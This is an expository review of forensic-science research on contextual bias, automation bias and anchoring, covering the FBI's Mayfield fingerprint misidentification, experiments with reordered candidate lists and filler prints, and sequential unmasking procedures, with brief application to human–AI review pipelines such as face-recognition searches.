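# Blinding and sequencing procedures in human–AI judgment: what forensic science offers and what the evidence supports

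## How one judgment contaminates another

Blinding means withholding information from the person or system making a judgment. Sequencing means releasing information in a fixed order, usually recording one answer before the next piece arrives. Medical researchers routinely blind drug trials, but forensic laboratories adopted both procedures late, after psychologists showed that knowing about a suspect can change how an examiner interprets a fingerprint. People and AI systems now often judge the same material one after the other, which raises a similar problem because the first judgment can influence the second.

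In a short pipeline, for example, a detective starts with a blurred still from a shop camera. An operator crops and brightens it, then submits it to a face-recognition system. The system compares this image, called the probe, with a database and returns a candidate list, which is a ranked set of possible matches. A reviewer goes through the list and confirms one of them.

Beliefs about the suspect can affect this process at several points. The operator may already suspect someone, and crop or brighten the picture accordingly. The system has no stake in the case, but its ranking depends on the picture it receives, so the effects of the operator's choices look like the machine's own finding. The reviewer sees ranks and scores before comparing any faces, and may also have heard about the suspect from the detective. The confirmed match then goes back to the detective, who may mention it to the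 next witness. If a language model replaces the face system, the weak points are much the same, except that the operator can convey a view through the wording of the question.

### Contextual bias, automation bias and anchoring

Contextual bias occurs when information that should have no bearing on a judgment, such as a suspect's criminal record, influences it. Automation bias occurs when people give a machine's output more weight than it merits, by accepting its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, discuss both and write that in automation bias, technology "usurps rather than supplements" the examiner's judgment. Anchoring occurs when the first answer or number a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it.

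Contextual bias comes from irrelevant information, such as a criminal record, which has no bearing on the shape of an ear no matter who supplies it or when. Automation bias is relying too heavily on an algorithm's score, even though a good algorithm's score is relevant evidence. Anchoring depends on the order in which the reviewer sees information, and a colleague's guess can cause it as well as a machine's score. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, illustrates the effect of order with an ambiguous shape printed between an A and a 14. People who start from the A tend to read the shape as a B, and people who start from the 14 often read it as 13. The biases overlap in practice, and a reviewer who opens a file at "98% match" may be subject to both automation bias and anchoring. The remedies differ, however, because a laboratory can withhold a criminal record permanently but can only postpone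 showing a search result that the reviewer has to assess.

In all of these cases, the person affected is trying to get the answer right, but people also alter evidence deliberately. Dror treats unwitting bias as the greater worry, because it is more common and harder to detect, but also describes police officers and experts who slant evidence on purpose because they think the end justifies it. If an operator retouches a photograph before a face search, as police officers have done, a reviewer who knows nothing about the case will compare the retouched face in good faith. Blinding the reviewer keeps out information about the case but does not address changes to the evidence itself. For that, somebody has to keep the original and log the edits. Blinding the operator does help with unintentional bias, since an operator who has no suspect in mind cannot crop the photograph to match one.

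### Why trying harder does not work

William Thompson argues in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011) that people cannot observe the processes by which they reach a judgment, so they cannot correct for an influence they never noticed. He was answering forensic scientists who, when he asked over the years why they did not use blind procedures, often replied that people of integrity don't need them. In one consumer study, shoppers compared four pairs of socks in a row and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked, they denied that position had mattered and attributed their choice to the socks themselves. Psychologists call this misplaced faith in introspection the introspection illusion. Dror adds that deliberately trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it, and that experience does not protect against bias, because experts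 rely more on expectation than novices do.

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested whether misleading context could change the judgments of working fingerprint examiners. Each of five examiners received a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague presented it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing. The examiners were told to ignore that story and look only at the prints. Four of the five changed their answer, three to a definite non-match and one to "insufficient information". The fullest account of the study is in Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011).

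Bias affects judgments of ambiguous items most. In an earlier experiment that Charlton describes, students judged pairs of prints after seeing emotional crime material and subliminal messages. The material shifted their answers on unclear pairs but not on clear matches or clear non-matches. Context seems to fill gaps in what people see rather than override what is clear. Stewart and Kukucka cite the same pattern for distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A biased opinion*, found a larger bias in fingerprint matching when time pressure made the task harder.

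This is a problem for any pipeline that includes a search engine. Computers do well on clean prints, as Charlton points out, so people are left to judge the partial and smeared ones. A larger database also makes the search more likely to return a close non-match, an item from a different source that looks very similar to the probe.

### The 17% finding

The best-known figure in this field comes from a second experiment of 2006, by Dror and Charlton alone. Six fingerprint examiners each re-judged eight pairs of prints from their own past casework, without knowing that they had seen them before. They had called four of the pairs matches and four non-matches, and half of each kind were difficult. Four of the eight pairs came with an everyday piece of misleading context. For an old non-match, it was that the suspect had confessed; for an old match, that the suspect had been in police custody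 at the time of the crime. The other four came with no story. Charlton gives the outcome of all 48 trials, which reduce to this:

| Earlier decision | Changed, no story | Changed, misleading story |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Non-match | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions (the 17%) when the context was misleading and 2 of 24 (8%) when there was no context. Stewart and Kukucka cite only the first figure. Chance could easily produce a gap of two decisions in 24, and one examiner made three of the six changes. Every change under misleading context moved away from a match. The confession story, which is the kind of context that might lead to an innocent person's conviction, changed no decisions in 12 trials. Five of the six changes were on difficult pairs.

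Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) provide the missing baseline in a much larger study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 examiners after seven months, under conditions designed to keep biasing context out, and the examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. So about one decision in ten changed even though nobody had given the examiners misleading information. Most of those changes were to "inconclusive", whereas three of the four changes under misleading context in the 2006 experiment were outright reversals. Against that baseline the 17% looks modest, but the four out of five in the Madrid experiment still looks high, even allowing for the small sample and the extreme story.

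The evidence for contextual bias no longer rests on six examiners alone. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. The 2006 experiment is better evidence that the effect deserved study than of how large it is.

### Cascades and snowballs

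Dror distinguishes two ways that bias can spread from one person to another in an investigation. In a bias cascade, the same biasing fact passes from one stage to the next. For example, a crime-scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record, collects samples with that in mind, and mentions it to the fingerprint examiner, who is then open to the same influence. In a bias snowball, each examiner is exposed to the original fact and to the conclusions of all the earlier examiners. A DNA examiner hears that an eyewitness picked out the suspect, and leans towards concluding that a mixed sample contains the suspect's DNA. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA examiner's conclusion.

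The stages can also influence each other in both directions. Thompson describes the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim picked him out, and a DNA analyst counted him among the possible contributors to a mixed sample. But the analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, so what looked to the jury like two independent pieces of evidence was closer to one. Later DNA testing excluded Sutton.

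Suppose two reviewers each let through one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the pair lets through one in a hundred. If the second goes along with whatever the first decided, the pair lets through one in ten, the same as one reviewer alone, even though both have signed the file. In the face-search pipeline, an operator's hunch cascades when the operator repeats it to the reviewer. It snowballs when it has also influenced a search result, which the reviewer then treats as a further reason to agree.

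Dror's account is conceptual and presents no new data. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) acknowledge in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* that nobody has measured how much contaminated forensic results alter real verdicts. As evidence of such an effect, they can cite only a simulation and the role of bad forensic results in wrongful convictions.

Four procedures aim to prevent one judgment from contaminating another or to detect when it has. The simplest is withholding, where the examiner never receives the biasing fact. Ordering is for facts that the examiner needs but should not have yet. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies and records the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. In a blind second examination, a colleague repeats the work without knowing the first result. Seeding, where someone slips test cases with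 known answers in among the real ones, measures error but does not prevent it by itself. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023). Convincing test cases are hard to make because real evidence tends to be in such bad condition.

### Who should know what

Blinding examiners requires a rule about what to withhold. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a former advisory body to the US Department of Justice, held that examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information, meaning what they need to answer the question set for them. Sikorski and Gebharter define task-relevance in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the suspect left the print, and E the print as it appears. A fact I is task-relevant if it changes the probability of E even for someone who already knows whether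 H is true, that is, if P(E | H, I) differs from P(E | H) or P(E | not-H, I) differs from P(E | not-H). The surface that the print came from is task-relevant because a rough surface breaks up the ridges whoever touched it. A confession is not, because it doesn't change the probability of the ridges looking as they do once we know whether the suspect left the print. Examiners still receive task-irrelevant facts. Dror cites a finding that over 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history.

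Relevant information can also bias examiners, which the rule does not address. In another of Charlton's experiments, 20 examiners counted the minutiae (ridge endings and forks) in ten crime-scene marks, seeing five alone and five beside the matching print. The average count was 12.7 for marks seen alone and 10.1 for those seen beside the print. An earlier study by other researchers had found no such effect, so the question is unsettled. Examiners need the suspect's print to make a comparison, but in Charlton's experiment seeing it appeared to change how they read the mark. Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, asks what to do with a fact that is slightly relevant and strongly biasing, and notes that the Commission expressed no view.

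Withholding information from examiners can also cause errors. The Open University's *CSI*, an article on bias in crime-scene work, describes a rape and homicide case in which detectives told the laboratory to look only for semen, and the examiners missed blood that was integral to the case. Thompson proposes dividing the work between a case manager and the examiners. The case manager sees the whole file, talks to the detectives, helps choose the tests, and decides what each examiner receives and when. An examiner might be told only the surface a print came from and the technique used to lift it, and reports in writing before learning anything else. The same person cannot do both jobs, so in the pipeline, an operator who has talked to the detective could not then review the candidate list. The case manager is still exposed to all the information, and one who favours a particular suspect could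 still choose badly what to send.

### A biased judgment can be right

Thompson accepts the standard objection that context often helps. For example, an analyst who is unsure about a smudged print hears that the suspect has admitted touching the object, and reports a match. Most confessions are true, so the analyst is now more likely to be correct. But the court may still be worse off, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

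The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reported match supports a shared source. It is the chance of a reported match if the prints share a source divided by the chance of one if they do not. Say a blind examiner reports a false match once in 10,000 different-source comparisons and nearly always recognises a true one. A reported match then has a ratio of about 10,000. If hearing about confessions raises the false-match rate to one in 1,000, the ratio drops by 90%, to about 1,000. A simultaneous rise in true matches would offset only a little of this drop. The jury also hears the confession directly, so it counts the confession twice, once on its own and once through the examiner's report.

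Some researchers argue that examiners should use other evidence when it makes them more accurate. Sikorski and Gebharter report that Curley, Munro and Lages read Stevenage and Bennett's results as showing that fingerprint examiners who know the DNA result are sometimes more reliable, and concluded that examiners should use it. Jeff Kukucka replied that a person with no training could score respectably by copying the DNA result, and that nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. His reply seems right whenever someone will later combine the fingerprint judgment with the DNA result.

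The gain in accuracy is also unreliable. In one study that Thompson cites, specialists reading heart scans raised many more false alarms when they knew the patient's history. Thompson's later modelling paper, *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023), shows that if an examiner requires slightly less similarity before declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply.

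Blinded judgments can still be wrong, because blinding doesn't prevent errors caused by poor images or oversights. In the first round of the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners who had no case information to mislead them wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same source, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error. False matches were rare, at 0.1%.

The value of an independent judgment depends on the reviewer's role. Thompson compares the forensic examiner to the technician who reads a scan, and the court to the physician who makes the diagnosis and ought to know everything. A reviewer who checks an AI system is like the technician, and if they see the system's answer before judging, their agreement adds little evidence that it is right. A reviewer who makes the final decision is like the physician and needs the system's answer, but the question remains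 of when they should see it.

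## Fingerprint searches: the Mayfield error and the shuffled candidate list

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and a fingerprint on the bag led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The print was another man's. The fullest account of the mistake is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Its investigators knew whose finger had left the print, which people who study forensic errors seldom do, so they could check each feature that the FBI had relied on.

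### From a candidate list to an arrest

The Spanish police sent images of 14 prints through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features on the print from the bag and searched for it in databases covering more than 47 million people. The system returned up to 20 candidates from each database, with their similarity scores. According to the review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Green found no match in the civil or terrorist files, but in the criminal file he settled on a print that the computer had scored fourth out of 20. He asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to compare the two prints side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then stopped working through the list, which was normal practice.

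When he made the match, Green knew only the candidate's FBI number and that the print came from a left index finger. The record he opened afterwards gave Mayfield's name, a dismissed burglary charge from his teens and his army service, but not his religion, which was Islam. Information about the suspect therefore can't explain the first mistake. Green knew he was working on a terrorist attack, but he had searched for matches to seven other prints from the same case under the same pressure and found none.

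FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Massey confirmed it on 19 March. Wieners agreed too, although the upper left part of the print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Two more colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but both stopped for lack of time. One of them may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. FBI procedures did not require anyone to record such doubts.

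On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident", without asking the Spanish for their reasons. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's position and did not expect the Spanish to present theirs. By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Wieners later admitted that if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism. The fingerprint match had led agents to investigate Mayfield's life, and what they found made the match harder to doubt.

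The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert whom the court had appointed to check the identification, agreed with it. On 19 May the Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print, and Mayfield went free the next day.

### A close non-match

The FBI at first blamed a poor digital image. The Inspector General's staff rejected that explanation in the chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, as did all seven outside experts on a panel the FBI had convened. The image was good enough for an examiner to avoid the error. A real resemblance between the prints first misled the examiners. As many as ten features on Mayfield's finger agreed with features on Daoud's in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The investigators knew of no earlier report of more than eight or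 nine such agreements between prints from different people. Moses said he had never seen or read of even eight.

Mayfield's print was on the list because the search had worked properly. A search system returns the prints most similar to the probe, which include the closest non-matches as well as the true source, if that person is in the database. A larger database is likely to contain more convincing non-matches. Suppose one finger in 100 million is similar enough to a given smudged print to fool an examiner. If detectives pick a suspect for reasons unrelated to the print, the chance that one of that person's ten fingers is such a lookalike is about one in ten million. A database of 47 million people holds 470 million fingers, so it should contain four or five lookalikes, and the search will tend to include them in the examiner's list.

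Experience points the same way. Ken Smith, a panel member who had spent 14 years on the board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners, recalled 25 to 30 false identifications. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This is one man's recollection, and without knowing what share of all identifications came from searches nobody can turn it into a rate. Still, an examiner who treats a database candidate like a suspect whom detectives found by other means is underestimating the risk. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that examiners had no guidelines on whether to demand more similarity from a candidate that a search had produced. (AFIS stands for Automated Fingerprint Identification System, the general name for such search engines.)

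### Reading features back into the print

Green charted 15 agreements, so these ten explain only part of the error. The other five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurs or breaks in the ridges that Green read as ridge endings, forks or dots after seeing something similar in Mayfield's print. The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning because the examiner uses the suspect's print to decide what the crime-scene print shows, then counts the result as agreement between the two.

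The best evidence for it comes from the seven features that Green had marked for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print. None of the five imaginary features was among them. Once he had Mayfield's print beside him, Green reinterpreted five of the seven. He changed three forks to ridge endings and one ridge ending to a fork, and moved another ridge ending over by one ridge. Each change brought his reading of the crime-scene print closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's fingerprint later showed that four of the five original readings had been right. Green told the investigators that he routinely ignored his original marking when he began a comparison, so he never had to ask why he had changed his mind.

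The examiners treated finer detail in the same way. They cited pores and tiny dots between the ridges as further agreement, but none of these matched anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", though they appeared in one of Mayfield's inked prints and not in another that the army had taken on the same day. The examiners explained each difference between the prints as a distortion or a second touch. Each explanation was plausible alone, but the identification depended on too many of them.

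Other work also suggests that the suspect's print changes what examiners see, though not always in the same direction. Green found additional features, whereas the examiners in Charlton's counting experiment marked fewer. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim studied the earlier decision of whether a crime-scene print is good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to call a print suitable when they saw it next to a non-matching print than when they saw it alone, even if the print was very poor. An examiner therefore also needs to decide whether a print is suitable before seeing any candidate.

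### Did the verifiers fail because they knew?

The outside panel said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General was more cautious and found insufficient evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes, colleagues described him as independent-minded, and there was no sign that he had hurried. The investigators also gave weight to Moses reaching the same answer, since he had no FBI colleagues to please.

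The argument from Moses is weaker than it looks because, although he was free of pressure from FBI colleagues, he was not blind. By his own account, the eight agreements he saw moved him "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew what that identification was. Wieners said that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. In about three years as unit chief, during which the unit made thousands of identifications, he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. That record might reflect either careful first examiners or verifiers who rarely disagreed with anyone. The case can't show which, since the resemblance between the prints might well have fooled a blind verifier too. It does show that agreement among these four experts was much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts would have been.

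### What the FBI changed

Fingerprint examiners divide their work into analysis of the crime-scene print, comparison with a known print, evaluation and verification. In 2004 the FBI's rules allowed examiners to revise the analysis during the comparison and did not require them to record either step. In its *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General's office recommended that examiners record the features they see before comparing, and give less weight to any they notice only afterwards. Because many searches end without an identification, the office worried about the extra work and suggested that an examiner might look briefly at the candidates first and, if one seemed promising, put that print aside and finish documenting the crime-scene print. This compromise is flawed because the examiner sees the candidate before finishing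 the documentation.

The FBI went further by requiring examiners to complete and document their analysis before viewing any known print, with no exception for database searches, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). An examiner who noticed a new feature during the comparison had to mark it on a second photograph, which left the first record intact. Researchers later built linear sequential unmasking around this linear order. The FBI urged caution about the late features in its training materials, but its rules still did not require examiners to discount them.

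Blind verification proved harder to introduce. An internal review had proposed one blind check per case report. Each package would include a decoy pair of prints, and up to a tenth of the packages would contain no match. Wieners and several examiners tried to make suitable decoys and found it difficult and slow. The laboratory chose instead to blind the second examination in cases that rested on a single print, where a false match does most harm because there is no other print to check it against. It also included single exclusions and inconclusive results, so a verifier could not assume that every package held a match. A supervisor picked the verifier from another team and supplied unmarked photographs instead of images from the search screen, which would have shown that the candidate came from a computer search. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the first result.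 In other cases the verifier still knew the first examiner's conclusion.

The laboratory also reviewed 205 identifications made between 1999 and 2004 that rested on a single print and a database search. It set aside 31 that already had a blind check or support from other prints, then re-examined the remaining 174 blind and confirmed them all. This is only partly reassuring, because zero errors in 174 is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%, and a second examiner's agreement does not prove that two prints share a source. The laboratory did not run a trial comparing the old procedures with the new, so the evidence that the reforms reduced errors consists mainly of examiners' statements that they now felt free to disagree.

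### The order of the candidate list

In Mayfield's case the examiner chose the fourth candidate, so he can hardly have been deferring to the computer's ranking. The outside panel believed that the power of a computer match had influenced Green, but the Office of the Inspector General rejected excessive faith in the search technology as an explanation. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested on a large scale whether rank sways examiners in general.

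The researchers gave 23 working fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. Each examiner received 160 lists of 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers had reordered the candidates within the lists so that the true match appeared in different positions. The examiners were used to lists that ran from most to least similar, and they had every reason to think the computer had set the order.

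According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary of the results, examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The position of the true match also affected how often they missed it, by excluding it or calling the comparison inconclusive. Examiners made false identifications even when the true match was further down the list. An examiner who stops at the first print judged a match, as Green did, would not see the true match below it.

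This is stronger evidence than most experiments on forensic bias can offer, because it comes from professional examiners who were doing real casework, not performing for a researcher. The experiment measures the effect of an order that examiners trust. Some of that effect might come from position alone, since people tire as they work down a list, and that part would remain even if the examiners knew the order meant nothing.

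### What shuffling costs

As a simple remedy, Gibb and Riemen (2023, quoted by Stewart and Kukucka) proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list before the examiner sees it. If examiners know the order is random, they have no reason to favour the first print or to examine the twelfth less carefully.

Shuffling the candidate list removes a ranking that is usually informative. Dror and Wertheim note that most true matches come back as the top candidate. An examiner who stops at the match therefore often needs only one comparison with a ranked list, but needs an average of eight with a shuffled list of 15, which is a substantial increase in work for a busy laboratory. Shuffling also hides evidence about each candidate. Suppose that 80 of every 100 true matches come back in first place and the other 20 are spread evenly over the remaining 14 places. Before anyone looks at the ridges, the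 first candidate is then 56 times as likely to be the source as the twelfth. A resemblance in twelfth place therefore deserves more suspicion than the same resemblance in first place, but an examiner with a shuffled list doesn't know which place a candidate came from.

The double-counting argument for hiding a confession applies to the search score only if someone else will weigh the score. If no one will, permanently hiding it discards information, so it seems better to reveal it later. The examiner can work through the shuffled list, record a conclusion on each candidate, then see the original ranks and record any changes to those conclusions. The 2012 experiment gives good reason to try this but doesn't show how well it works, because none of its examiners knew the lists had been rearranged.

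Shuffling the candidate list would probably not have prevented the Mayfield error. Shuffling removes the influence of rank but leaves lookalike prints on the list, and Green mistook one of those for a match.

### Adding prints that are known to be wrong

In 2013, Wells and colleagues proposed the filler-control method, which is modelled on the police line-up. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with several others, one from the suspect and the rest "fillers" from people known to be innocent. Because the examiner does not know which print is the suspect's, information about the suspect is less likely to bias the comparison. If the examiner matches a filler, the laboratory immediately knows that this is an error, which it would almost never learn from an ordinary comparison. Over time, the laboratory can use these errors to calculate an error rate for each examiner and technique. Wells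 and colleagues also expected examiners to become less overconfident when told of their mistakes.

A team at Arizona State University and Iowa State University tested that last claim in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025). They ran the same experiment on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. Each participant watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints, four of which came from the suspect. Half of the experiment used the standard method, with one suspect print to compare. The other half used the filler-control method, which placed the suspect's print among three fillers, close non-matches picked by a search system. Participants who chose a filler learned immediately that it belonged to an innocent person.

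| Judgment | Undergraduates, standard | Undergraduates, fillers | Forensic students, standard | Forensic students, fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect left the print** | | | | |
| Matched the suspect (correct) | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| "No match" | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| **Suspect did not leave the print** | | | | |
| Matched the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
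| Matched a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| "No match" (correct) | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by about two thirds, mostly because participants mistakenly chose fillers instead. They also prevented many correct matches. A match to the suspect became more trustworthy. Among undergraduates, such matches were right 74% of the time with fillers and 65% without, and among forensic students, 82% with fillers and 69% without. But a "no match" answer became weaker evidence of innocence. Under the standard method, undergraduates said "no match" about twice as often when the suspect was innocent as when the suspect was the source. With fillers, the ratio fell to 1.3.

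Fillers made participants more overconfident. Their confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments, whereas the two differed by no more than about five points under the standard method. The gap did not shrink over the eight trials, despite frequent feedback. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to difficulty, since people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks and picking from four similar prints is harder than judging one. How they counted errors also matters, because their accuracy figure treated a match to a filler as a false match when the suspect was innocent, even though a laboratory would catch that mistake before it reached a court. When undergraduates matched a print to the suspect with over 90% confidence, they were correct 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. The forensic students showed a similar difference,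 but their numbers were too small for it to be statistically significant.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to working examiners. The students wrongly matched about a third of innocent suspects under the standard method, whereas the professionals in the study by Ulery and colleagues made false matches in 0.1% of different-source comparisons. Only two of the 105 forensic students had ever worked as fingerprint examiners. Participants could not answer "inconclusive", as a cautious professional might when faced with four near-identical prints, and eight trials gave them little time to learn from feedback. The experiments still undermine the assumption that feedback from fillers will correct overconfidence by itself, and they suggest keeping the method for settings where a false match is the main danger, such as database searches.

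The researchers prefer an untested design by Guyll and Madon. A go-between gives the examiner two pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair with a known answer, without revealing which is which. Each comparison stays as easy as it is now, and the mock pairs still yield an error rate. This is close to the decoy scheme that the FBI gave up as too laborious, but the 2025 experiments suggest that decoys could be easier to find, since a search engine had already found the close non-matches they used. A mock pair would reveal an examiner who makes frequent mistakes. It would not have flagged the match to Mayfield, because a correct answer on one pair is weak evidence that the examiner will recognize a rare lookalike in the other.

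## Tests of releasing information in a fixed order

In 2008 eleven scientists and lawyers proposed that DNA examiners read the crime-scene evidence before they see a suspect's sample, an order the FBI also chose for its examiners. They called it sequential unmasking. Researchers later extended it to other comparisons, and then to expert decisions of any kind. Their arguments rested mainly on existing psychological research on bias. Direct tests of the ordering came much later, and two of them found that irrelevant information biased people's final judgments even when they received it late.

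### Sequential unmasking for DNA

A DNA profile lists the genetic variants, called alleles, that a laboratory finds at a fixed set of places in the genome. A good sample from one person needs little interpretation, but with a degraded sample or a mixture from several people, the analyst has to judge how many people contributed and whether the test missed some of their alleles, which is called dropout. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can attribute a missing allele to dropout without noticing that they would have interpreted the same sample differently for another suspect.

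In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret crime-scene samples before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst first records the alleles in each sample, the number of contributors and the likelihood of dropout, and lists the alleles that would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and deduces the profile of the remaining, unknown contributor. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit that profile before the analyst sees the suspect's.

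The analyst has to calculate what share of people would be included before seeing the suspect's profile, because seeing it can lead the analyst to loosen the rule for inclusion. Suppose one person in 10,000 fits the written description, but the suspect lacks one of the required alleles and the analyst attributes the gap to dropout. That looser rule might include one person in 500, so a report that still gives the figure as one in 10,000 overstates the evidence twentyfold.

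Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with the principle but objected that nobody knew how often this bias occurred, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to such a widespread effect, and cited eight studies from other fields. Brent Ostrum then pointed out that four of the eight had tested only students, one was a meta-analysis of two earlier studies, and one, with 180 mental health experts, had found no statistically significant bias. Wells's point that a laboratory would not know whether the procedure worked still holds, although there is now much better evidence that context biases forensic examiners.

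### Limiting second thoughts

The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first reading as often as they liked if they documented each change. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) thought this too permissive, although four of the seven had helped write the original proposal. Documenting a biased change makes the bias easier to spot but doesn't undo the change. They didn't want to forbid changes either, because examiners sometimes notice an honest oversight when they see a suspect's sample. They proposed linear sequential unmasking (LSU) as a compromise.

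In a fingerprint case, the examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records a level of confidence beside each mark, perhaps by colour, with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. The examiner receives the suspect's print only after this step, and then compares the two. If the comparison suggests that the first reading was wrong, the examiner may revise it, but only in writing and within limits.

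Dror and colleagues suggested several limits. A laboratory could cap changes at a fixed number or at a share of the features marked. It could also let examiners add features but not delete any. That rule would have stopped the FBI examiner in the Mayfield case from reinterpreting his original marks, but not from adding the five features that did not exist.

Their most developed suggestion is to base the rules for revision on the confidence ratings. An examiner could freely revise a mark rated as doubtful, but changing one rated as certain would require a blind review by a colleague or be prohibited. The ratings could also help identify difficult prints early. If most of a print is rated yellow and red, several examiners could read it independently and agree on its features before any of them sees a suspect's print. However, an examiner could avoid the limits on revision by rating every mark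 as doubtful.

The 2015 letter contains no data on which limit works best or whether any of them works. Laboratories can also easily omit the limits when they adopt the procedure. The official forensic dictionary entry, NIST's *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, defines it only as a procedure for examining documents in the best order to reduce bias, so a laboratory could meet that definition without recording confidence or restricting changes.

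### Ordering everything in the file

LSU requires the examiner to have two things to compare. A pathologist or crime-scene investigator often has only one, along with information about it. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka therefore proposed LSU-Expanded, or LSU-E, which applies to any expert decision. They also hoped it would reduce noise, the tendency of experts to disagree with each other and with themselves even without bias.

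LSU-E orders information by three criteria: biasing power (how strongly it pushes the expert towards a particular conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning varies from one expert to another) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). Experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Dror gives the example of a detective, who should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness statements.

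Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet. A case manager or examiner enters each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and writes down a plan for limiting any harm. The worksheet reverses two of the scales, so that low numbers are always better. These are some of the ratings they suggest for fingerprint work:

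| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene print | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranks and scores from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

For a database search, the examiner enters the ranks and similarity scores as the information and the search system as the source. Biasing power gets a 4 because of the experiment with reordered candidate lists. Irrelevance gets a middle score of 3 because the examiner can compare ridges without the ranks but presumably needs them to complete the analysis. The plan is to shuffle the candidates and reveal the ranks only after the examiner records a decision. A second analyst runs the search, and the examiner must justify any change of mind in writing.

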